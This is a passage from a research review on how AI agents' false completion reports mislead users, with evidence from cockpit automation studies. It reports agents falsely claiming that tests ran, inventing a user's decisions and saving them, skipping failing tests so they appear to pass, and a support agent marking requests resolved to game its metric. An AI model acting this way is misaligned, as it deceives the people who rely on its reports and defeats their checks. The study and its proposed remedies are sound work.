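They suggest, but did not test, that training may reward reports that look complete, because the people or programs that grade a model's work can't always tell whether it did what it claims. OpenAI has given a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and says it reduced them by rewarding honest admissions of failure during training. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 per cent of the incomplete reviews.

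The objection is right that the term "mode confusion" explains nothing about the machine. It also shows why the term needs a limit. If an agent gives the wrong date for a meeting and the user believes it, she is wrong about the meeting but not about which steps the agent performed. Counting her error as mode confusion would mean counting every false statement by a machine.

The cause of the false belief also affects what would correct it. The Asiana pilot misunderstood a rule of the autothrottle, and better training could have taught him the rule. A user who knew all six of Claude Code's permission modes could still believe an agent's false report that it had attached the handbook.

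## How often users of agents are misled, and whether they notice

The laboratory tests of false reports had no human readers, so the closest evidence on misled users comes from logged coding sessions and complaints that users posted online.

### Developers who objected

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on 1,639 projects between September 2024 and April 2026. Of these sessions, 14,789 came from chat histories that developers had published alongside their code. The other 5,785 came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to be logged.

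The researchers looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session and listed the episodes it found, with a quotation for each. A second pass by the same model cut the list from 29,896 candidates to 16,118, removing, for example, those in which the developer had not objected to anything. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93 per cent to be genuine. They also rated how completely the method had covered 30 sessions, giving an average of 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model then sorted the episodes by type, and its labels matched the experts' 84 per cent of the time.

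In 22.58 per cent of the episodes, the agent had misreported the status of its work. Typically it claimed that an upload, a test run or a deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it hadn't. Other agents said a feature worked when it still failed. Tang and colleagues count both kinds of misreport together, although a developer who believed a false claim about a test run would have had mode confusion, while one who believed that a feature worked might only have been wrong about its quality.

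Between February 2025 and April 2026, objections of all kinds became less frequent relative to the number of messages developers sent, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. That share could have grown just because other problems, such as faulty code, declined faster. It may also have grown because developers moved from agents in code editors, where misreporting accounted for 20 per cent of episodes, to agents on the command line, where it accounted for 27 per cent. Tang and colleagues found that the share also rose within each setting, but not by a statistically significant amount. The evidence that false reports are a growing problem is therefore weak.

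Only 9.33 per cent of the episodes were visibly resolved before the log ended. Others may have been fixed without comment, since people are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that a repair worked. In 91.49 per cent of the resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. In 5.52 per cent the developer took over, and in 2.99 per cent the agent corrected itself. The method made a low rate of self-correction almost inevitable, because an episode was counted only if a developer had objected. An agent that corrected a false report before anyone complained would not appear, so these figures don't establish that agents rarely catch their own mistakes.

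Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined cases in which a developer challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and 12.71 minutes of the agent's time. That time excludes the gaps before the developer's messages, so it does not show how long anyone had believed the report.

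In one of their examples, a user reported errors about missing database tables, and the agent added code that it said would ensure the tables existed. She restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent found the cause only after she objected. Its new code skipped every instruction for creating a table because each one began with a comment. Like the pilots whom Woods and Sarter described, she learned of the problem from what the system did rather than what it displayed.

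### Reports that would mislead a reader

Another group of researchers used a language model, Claude Opus 5, to look for overselling in 8,600 transcripts from SWE-chat and their own work with coding agents, rather than relying on anyone to object. They defined overselling as cases where a reasonable user who read only the agent's prose would form a false picture of the work, and the agent had the information to give a true one.

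The judge first collected the agent's claims, such as "all tests pass", and then searched the transcript for evidence. It counted a claim as overselling if the transcript contradicted it, or if the agent said it had confirmed something it never checked. The false picture also had to matter to what the user would do next, and an accurate statement, such as "I did not run the tests", had to have been easy to make. A caveat excused a claim only if it named the particular gap. A later correction did not excuse the claim, because the user could already have acted on it.

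Severe overselling appeared in 1.8 per cent of sessions. A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences, such as hiding that untested code had gone live, or was blatant, such as an invented test result. The figure excludes milder cases. In one, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although it could not see the page, which was behind a login. The user could have checked the link at a glance.

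In one severe case, a user started a planning procedure in which the agent was supposed to interview them and record their decisions for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty answer sixteen times. Each time, the agent made up a choice and attributed it to the user, and it then saved these choices to the project's history as the user's decisions. The user wrote back that they were "really confused" about why they had not been asked any questions.

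This user could catch the error because they remembered not answering anything. The other agents meant to follow the file had no way to detect it, so they would have treated the decisions as real. Users can't rely on memory in the same way to check whether an agent ran the tests.

The researchers refined the judge's instructions by checking its verdicts on 100 random sessions and comparing them with a small human-labelled set. They also had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against every severe verdict, with the power to overturn it. These steps remove false alarms but don't find cases the judge missed. The instructions also told the judge to treat doubtful cases as not severe, and the researchers found misleading omissions hard to detect. The true rate of severe overselling is therefore probably somewhat higher than 1.8 per cent.

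Yang and colleagues found a much higher rate of reports with any inaccuracy. They drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat and took one report from each where they could, which left 435 after they removed unsuitable ones. One researcher compared every report with the work that came before it, and another checked the labels. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24 per cent). With a sample of this size, chance alone could put that rate off by four or five percentage points in either direction.

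The two results are compatible because the 37 per cent includes any claim that went beyond the evidence, however minor, while the 1.8 per cent includes only severe cases. Both results rest largely on SWE-chat, which Tang and colleagues also used, so the three studies are not independent. All three mostly describe developers who were willing to publish their work.

### What users complain about, and what they think they would notice

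*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) uses complaints instead of transcripts. The researchers, from Microsoft and the Georgia Institute of Technology, gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums about AI and used GPT-5.1 to find those describing an agent that had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. The model found 4,367 such posts, describing 6,623 failures, and sorted the failures into 23 categories. On 95 posts that two people had also labelled, about 95 per cent of the model's labels were right, but it found only about two thirds of the failures.

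Agents misreported their own actions in 679 of the failures, or 10.3 per cent. In one post, which the researchers paraphrase, a user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so.

Two smaller categories also concern which parts of a job the agent is handling. In 204 failures, agents gave false information about the tools they had. One said it couldn't email anyone, although it was connected to the user's Gmail account. If the user believed the agent, she would send the message herself or not send it at all.

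In another 52 failures, agents acted outside the role or mode the user had given them, for example by changing files when they were supposed to be planning. Mittal and colleagues list "mode error" as the nearest established term, but here the user could be right about the mode even though the agent did not keep to it. She would have mode confusion if she kept believing the agent was only planning.

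The researchers then surveyed 73 regular users of agents, nearly half of them software engineers. Each person read about five of the categories, each with a short scenario that a model had written from real posts. They rated how serious the failure was and how easy it was, or would be, to notice, on scales from 1 to 5. Each category received 14 to 17 sets of ratings.

Across the 23 categories, people tended to rate failures that seemed more serious as harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. People rated misreported actions as both relatively serious and relatively hard to notice.

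These ratings are opinions, and nobody in the study had to detect a failure. People who had experienced a type of failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than people who had not experienced it but found it plausible. Experience may teach users what to look for. The difference could also be an effect of the question, because anyone who had believed a false report and never found out would have answered that they had not experienced one.

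People have trouble recalling even the failures they have noticed. When asked to describe a time an agent had let them down, before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants gave a specific failure. Their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories, but after they read the scenarios, every category had at least one participant who reported experiencing it. Asking users whether an agent has ever misled them would therefore miss many cases, including some they had noticed.

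### Why the percentages cannot be compared

The main figures in these studies are shares of different things:

| Study | Figure | Share of what | What it takes to be counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected | A developer objects in the chat, and a model labels the problem as misreporting |
| The overselling study | 1.8% | Coding sessions | A model judges that the agent severely oversold its work |
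| Mittal and colleagues | 10.3% | 6,623 failures described on Reddit | A user posts about the failure, and a model labels it as a misreported action |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% | 435 reports, one per session | Two researchers find a claim that the records contradict or don't support |

The rates depend heavily on the denominator. The 679 failures are 10.3 per cent of all failures in the Reddit study but equal to only about 0.4 per cent of the number of posts. In the study by Tang and colleagues, 22.58 per cent of episodes is about 3,640 episodes, or roughly 18 for every 100 sessions. Neither conversion gives the chance that a user will be misled, because many Reddit posts are not about a particular task and one session can contain several episodes.

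These figures therefore don't show that misreporting is twice as common among developers as among Reddit users, or that it became rarer when researchers judged whole sessions. A share of complaints can also rise or fall without any change in how agents report. If agents stopped wasting users' time and money, a common complaint on Reddit, misreported actions would make up a larger share of the remaining complaints.

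### The errors that nobody caught

Developers' objections and Reddit posts record only errors that someone noticed. A user with mode confusion does not know she has it, and if she never finds out that the tests did not run, her case is missing from both. The overselling study and the check of 435 reports don't have this gap, because they did not depend on users noticing errors. They measure whether reports were misleading, but not whether anyone believed them.

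| What happens | Does the user have mode confusion? | Would an objection or post record it? | Would a check of reports count it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent falsely says it ran the tests; the user checks at once and objects | No | Yes | Yes |
| She believes it, finds out later and objects | Yes, until she finds out | Yes | Yes |
| She believes it, finds out later and runs the tests herself | Yes, until she finds out | No | Yes |
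| She believes it and never finds out | Yes | No | Yes |
| She never reads the report | Not because of the report | No | Yes |
| The report is true, but she takes it to mean that the fix is in her own folder | Yes | Only if she notices and complains | No |

Records of objections leave out confusion that nobody discovered, but they also include careful users who were never confused. The number of misled users could therefore be higher or lower than the number of objections. A rise in objections could mean that agents were misleading more people or that more people were checking.

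Judging by a rough comparison of the studies, many misleading reports probably drew no objection. Yang and colleagues began with 1,221 objections to inaccurate reports that Tang and colleagues had identified, apparently all from SWE-chat. If so, there were about 21 objections for every 100 of its 5,785 sessions, and the share of sessions with an objection was lower, because some sessions probably had several. Yet 37 per cent of the randomly chosen reports contained a false or unsupported claim, even though the researchers checked only one report per session.

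The comparison is rough because the two teams used different standards, and the search for objections missed some. A developer who did not object may have believed the claim, corrected the problem without mentioning it, or decided it was too minor to matter. The logs do not show how often each happened.

### How to measure what users believe

To find out how often users have mode confusion, researchers would need to ask them what the agent did and compare the answers with the transcript. No published experiment appears to have done this, although a search could easily miss a recent one. Shome and colleagues asked people what they thought an agent was doing, but did not check the answers against the transcript.

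The study in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) comes close to measuring how often users are misled. After each task, participants had to "explain what the agent did and why". The researchers recorded whether each explanation mentioned a step or outcome, described how a change came about, named a formula, identified a mistake by the agent, or referred to a particular cell or value. These measures show how detailed a person's understanding was, but not how often someone believed the agent had performed a step when it hadn't.

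An experiment could measure how often users are misled about what an agent has done. Researchers would ask regular users of coding agents to have an agent fix a fault in a program, and would control which steps the agent performed. For example, it might edit the code and commit the change, but neither run the tests nor push the result to the shared server. The researchers would randomly give each participant a report that said the tests had not run, did not mention them, or falsely said they had passed. Responses to the second report would show what users assume when a step isn't mentioned, and responses to the third would show how often they accept a false claim without checking it.

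Before asking any questions, the researchers would have the participant do something that depends on the belief, such as deciding whether to put the program live or telling a colleague what remained to be done. The order matters because questions can prompt people, as they did some of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's study. Afterwards, the participant would say whether the agent had performed each step, with "I don't know" as an option:

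| Step | What the agent did | Participant's answer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit the code | Did it | Did it | Correct |
| Run the tests | Did not do it | Did it | Mode confusion |
| Commit the change | Did it | I don't know | Unaware, but not confused |
| Push to the server | Did not do it | Did not do it | Correct, perhaps by luck |

The researchers would also ask participants to explain their answers. A participant might correctly say that the agent had not pushed the change, but only because they believed it never does. That participant would probably be wrong after the permission mode changed.

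To find out whether users notice, the researchers could let participants keep working and record when and how each one discovered the mistake, such as by reading the transcript, running the tests or seeing the program fail. Some would still be mistaken at the end of the session, and records of objections and complaints would not include them.

Such an experiment would still not give a rate for everyday use, because the researchers would decide how often the agent skipped a step, and people tend to be more careful when they know someone is watching. But it would show what share of users believe a given kind of report. Researchers could combine that share with counts of misleading reports from real sessions to estimate how many users are wrong about what their agent has done.

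## Ways to show which functions are active and which steps were done

The best evidence on whether showing people a system's state corrects their beliefs comes from cockpits, where it often doesn't.

### Displays that pilots overlook

When a mode changes, many airliners draw a green box around the new label for a few seconds. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes Boeing researchers who found that pilots still missed 30 to 40 per cent of these changes. He also cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers changed the vertical mode without a command from the pilots. The display announced each change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

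In an eye-tracking study, twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew an hour-long simulator flight and looked at basic readings such as speed much more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed modes. At other times they looked at a label without working out what it meant for the aircraft. Mumaw and Billman add in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that a person can also be aware of something without looking directly at it. So eye-tracking alone cannot show whether a pilot knew the mode.

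Adding labels to the same strip would probably not help much, because the existing ones already take effort to interpret. To find out whether a 777's automation is controlling the speed, a pilot first reads the autothrottle label. If it is not SPD, the autothrottle may be on without controlling the speed, so the pilot has to check whether the pitch mode controls it. Even if it does, the speed is under automatic control only if the autopilot is flying the aircraft, which a separate label shows.

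One alternative is to draw a green border around a reading, such as airspeed, whenever the automation controls it. The border marks automated subfunctions where pilots already look. In a simulator test with 20 people, 12 of them qualified pilots, participants looked for shorter periods and reported less workload with the borders than with the standard display. The results do not show whether they missed fewer mode changes. The test also covered only flight with the autopilot on, whereas the Asiana pilot had switched it off. In addition, the border disappears when the automation stops controlling the speed, and pilots can be slow to notice a disappearance.

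Sound is harder to miss, but the professional pilots in the same test strongly opposed spoken announcements of mode changes. An airliner has about 25 thrust, roll and pitch modes, according to the Boeing researchers, so a sound for every change could become a nuisance that crews ignore. In its guidance to manufacturers, the FAA suggests that sounds may be warranted in more serious situations, such as when the autopilot is nearing its limits and may soon disconnect. For ordinary changes, it recommends a visual cue, such as a box or flashing, for about ten seconds. The 777 already gave this cue for HOLD, but it did not help the Asiana crew.

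UN Regulation 171, which covers car systems that assist with steering and speed under the driver's supervision, also sets rules on the status information drivers must receive. Such rules are a useful minimum, but Tesla's chime and icon did not prevent the crashes in which drivers had accidentally cancelled Autosteer.

### Fewer modes, and functions that switch together

Designers can instead give people less to keep track of. Rosenkrans describes a Boeing proposal for a new autopilot and flight director system with seven modes. Its labels would describe what the aircraft is doing, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN", and the same modes would serve for cruising, landing and abandoning a landing. According to Aviation Today, Boeing's redesigned control panel has separate regions for sideways movement, height and speed. Each region shows whether the aircraft's movement, height or speed is "linked"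 to the programmed route or follows a target the pilot entered.

Riley led a team at Honeywell that tried to remove all modes from the entry of instructions. Pilots enter commands in the form that air traffic controllers use. To cross a point called Farmington above 23,000 feet, for example, a pilot presses a key marked CROSS, types the code for Farmington and chooses "above" from the options on the screen. Ten pilots entered a route and a series of changes to it in about half the time they needed with a modern graphical planning tool. They needed about 15 minutes of training. But Riley was evaluating his own team's design, and the test measured speed and ease of use, not whether pilots knew what the automation was doing during a flight.

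Another approach is to make functions switch off together, as Tesla's single-pull setting does when a driver overrides the steering. Drivers then lose the option of keeping their speed while they steer around a pothole, and 777 pilots would likewise lose the convenience of HOLD if Boeing removed it.

Pilots lose less when they change modes if protections work in every mode. Some protections currently depend on the mode, and pilots are unlikely to notice. Boeing told a safety seminar in 2007 that when an airliner cruises in lateral navigation mode, in which the automation follows the programmed route, the system keeps the aircraft from banking more steeply than its available thrust allows. If the pilot selects a heading instead to avoid a storm, that protection is gone. A common precaution is to set the bank limit to 10 degrees by hand. If the automation applied the thrust-based limit in both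 modes, pilots would not need to remember which one had it.

A function that pilots cannot override has its own danger, however. Rosenkrans cites an Airbus A300 that crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994 after the crew and the autopilot worked against each other. Designers therefore have to let pilots override a protection and make it obvious when a pilot has done so.

The same idea applies to coding agents. If the software blocked a change from being saved to the project's history until it passed the tests, every saved change would have been tested, and the user would have fewer possible states to keep in mind. But nobody could save unfinished work, which programmers often want to do before trying something risky. A team could apply the rule only to the main branch, but users would then have to know which branch a change was on.

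### Calling out changes, and training

Airlines also rely on procedures. The Flight Safety Foundation advises pilots to call out every mode change and to check that they have the right knob or button before using it. In 1998, the trade association of US airlines recommended that pilots scan the mode display deliberately, and not only to confirm their own selections, because many mode changes happen without pilot action. Rosenkrans reports both recommendations but gives no measurement of how many mode changes pilots would catch by following them.

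Pilots can only call out mode changes that they notice. In December 2007, a Boeing 737 was turning to a new heading when it met turbulence from another aircraft. The flight director switched from following the selected heading to following the pilot's control movements. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft went about 70 degrees off course before air traffic control corrected them.

A second pilot helps less if both pilots look at the same things. *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) compared where the two pilots in a crew looked. When the flying pilots looked less at the main flight display and more at the navigation display, the monitoring pilots did much the same. Jarvis suggests that some accidents blamed on too little monitoring may have happened because both pilots were monitoring the same instruments. Airlines could give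 the monitoring pilot particular readings to watch whenever the other pilot is busy with the route.

It might also help if pilots called out who is handling the subfunction along with the mode label. "Hold" was the correct callout for the mode active at San Francisco, but a pilot who believed that the autothrottle would resume controlling speed by itself could have said it without worrying. "Nobody has the speed" would have been much harder to say and ignore. This is only a suggestion, and pilots would need to understand the modes well enough to make the callout correctly.

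Training can teach them, though the United captain Sumwalt questioned shows its limits. The airlines' association also suggested collecting pilots' reports of confusion and using them in training to correct what pilots expect. Asiana could have used its ground instructor's warning about HOLD this way.

### Checking the work instead of the report

Because a completion report can be false, users need a record that the agent did not write. If an agent says that it sent an email, the user can check the sent folder. For code, many teams use a separate service that tests each version the agent pushes and attaches the result to that version. If the agent edits the code afterwards, the new version has no result until the service has tested it.

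Some users have adopted such checks after a bad experience. Mittal and colleagues asked their 73 participants how they would respond to the failures they read about. One had discarded an agent's excessive changes and made a small fix by hand, and now inspects the changed lines before saving instead of trusting the agent's summary. Participants were especially likely to propose manual checks for failures in which an agent misrepresented something. Across all failures, though, the most common long-term answer was to give the agent different instructions (36 per cent of the proposals). Telling an agent to be honest may produce better reports, but it doesn't give the user an independent way to check them.

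An agent's running commentary is also not independent evidence of what it did. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use three commercial agents to plan trips, edit images and do other tasks. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the action it took. In one travel task, the list recorded a click on 4 July as the start date, but the screenshot showed that 9 July was selected. Zhou and colleagues don't say how often this happened, and eight people are too few to give a reliable rate. But a list of actions can be wrong even when it looks like a log, so a screenshot or the tool's own output is better evidence.

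Mittal and colleagues recommend that software show users evidence of what it did after a task, such as screenshots or short video replays. They also suggest grouping an agent's actions under the user's goals, because a long chronological list leaves users to work out which entries matter. The agent's report could also link each claim to the tool result behind it, so that a user who reads "all tests pass" can open the test output. Ordinary software would have to create or check these links, since a model that invents a result could also cite the wrong one.

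Checks of this kind exposed the false reports in AppWorld and in the 160 browser runs, but in both cases someone had specified the correct result in advance. People who ask an agent for a one-off job rarely do that. A general check, such as looking for a message in the sent folder, takes little effort but does not show whether the message contains the right facts.

These experiments did not test whether people use the evidence when they have it. Mittal and colleagues did not test their recommendations, and the small study by Zhou and colleagues is only partly encouraging. Participants could look through each agent's history but failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials. Two of those five involved a hotel that was arguably an acceptable choice. In the other three, which used a cooking game, they noticed that something had gone wrong but could not find the first mistake, partly because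 they expected the agent to correct itself.

### Tools that report their own failures

The model in the rigged-tool experiment accurately reported failures that the tool signalled, so one remedy is to make tools return an error whenever they have no usable answer. A bank lookup, for example, could check that the balance is a number and report a failure if it finds "#Zx!!" instead. Sethi and colleagues propose this but leave it for future work. Each tool would need its own rule, and some bad data, such as last month's balance without a date, would still look normal.

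A simpler change is to add an instruction to the model's prompt. In one test, the instruction required the model to write a line reading either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, and listed the kinds of result that count as a failure. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1 to 0.87 per cent. Of the 688 questions, 92 went from a dishonest answer to an honest one, and one went the other way.

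Simply telling the model to check the tool's output worked less well:

| Change to the prompt | Dishonest answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 14.10% |
| Keep the instruction to rely on the tool, and add one to check its output | 6.54% |
| Replace the instruction to rely on the tool with one to check its output | 4.51% |
| Add the status line | 0.87% |

Sethi and colleagues think the status line works better because it gives the model a recognised alternative to answering. They examined the prompts supplied with nine toolkits for building agents and found no instructions for what a model should do when a tool fails. Adding the status line to three of these prompts also reduced dishonest answers, though not as far. With CrewAI's prompt, for example, the rate fell from 28.29 to 6.09 per cent on the half of the subject areas reserved for the final test.

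A simple program can read the status line and warn the user, without a second model to judge the answer. When the model wrote FAILED in the status line, its answer was honest more than 99 per cent of the time. When it left out the line, it fabricated an answer almost half the time, so a missing line is also a reason for suspicion.

The main gap in this evidence is that every tool in the experiment failed. A model that wrote FAILED every time would have scored perfectly, so the results do not show how often the instruction would make a model reject good data. Users who saw many false warnings would probably stop reading them. The model also writes the status line itself, so the line is weaker evidence than an error from the tool.

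### Deciding when the user should check

Checking every step takes so long that the user might as well do the job, but checking only at the end can mean redoing most of the work. Zhou and colleagues built a model to find the best times to check along the way. It follows the routine they saw people use: look at the result, search for the first wrong step if something is off, explain the correction, and wait while the agent redoes the work from that point.

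Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. In simplified notation, the expected time to finish is:

T(i, j) = c + P × T*(j) + Σ Q(m) × [d(m) + f + r(m) + T*(m − 1)]

Here *c* is the time the check takes, and P is the probability that every step since the last check is right. T*(j) is the expected time to finish from step *j* if all later checks come at the best moments. The sum covers each step *m* where the first mistake could have happened, and Q(m) is the probability that it happened there. For each *m*, the user spends d(m) finding the mistake and *f* explaining it, the agent spends r(m) redoing the work, and the job continues from the last good step. A program works backwards from the end of the task and picks the *j* with the lowest total.

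The best schedule for checking an agent's work depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. For example, suppose an agent has two steps left, a check takes five seconds, searching for a mistake takes five seconds per step, and redoing a step takes 20 seconds. The time spent explaining the mistake is left out because it is the same on either schedule. If each step has a 70 per cent chance of being right, checking after each step takes about 36 seconds on average, and checking only at the end takes about 41. At 90 per cent, checking only at the end is faster, at about 14 seconds compared with 17.

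Zhou and colleagues then tested the model's schedules on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played the cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. With the scheduled checks, people finished in an average of 229 seconds, 13.54 per cent less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the scheduled checks.

The checks saved time mostly when the agent made a mistake early. They cut total time by about 29 per cent for mistakes near the start and about 2 per cent for mistakes in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent for late ones. The average saving therefore depends on where the researchers placed the mistakes. Each person also saw a mistake in six of their seven trials, which gave them good reason to read the checks carefully. A user whose agent is right 19 times out of 20 may start approving checks without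 reading them, much as pilots pay less attention to automation that usually works.

The model also assumes that users judge correctly at each check, and treats every earlier step as right once they have approved a later one. If a user approves a finished page, the schedule does not return to a test that never ran. The model counts only time, so it would treat sending an email to the wrong client the same as putting the wrong item in a shopping basket. Zhou and colleagues suggest including factors other than time and requiring a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. If the user cannot undo an action, such as sending an email, the check has to come first, because a later one can only reveal the damage.

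### Mistakes that get past each remedy

Even when a remedy works as intended, some mistakes remain:

| Remedy | A mistake it would not correct |
| --- | --- |
| A clearer mode display | The driver knows that Autopilot is on but thinks it responds to red lights |
| Functions that switch off together | The driver thinks Autopilot is on when it never engaged |
| Calling out mode changes | Both pilots know the mode but misunderstand what it does |
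| Looking in the sent folder | The email went out without the attachment, and the user sees only the subject line |
| Tools that return an error | The tool works, but the agent looked up the wrong account |
| Scheduled checks | The agent skipped a step that leaves no trace on the screen |

Similarly, automated tests can pass while part of the work is missing, as in the experiment with 222 tests. An agent can also change the tests. One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' collection asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped. A separate service would then have reported no failures. A team can guard against this by having the service report the number of skipped tests and by requiring a person to approve any change to the test files.

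That works only if the agent cannot alter the record people use to check it. Another user described a customer support agent that was judged on how quickly it resolved requests. It learned to mark requests as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. A manager who distrusted the agent's report and checked the database would have found the same false status there, and would have had to ask the customers.
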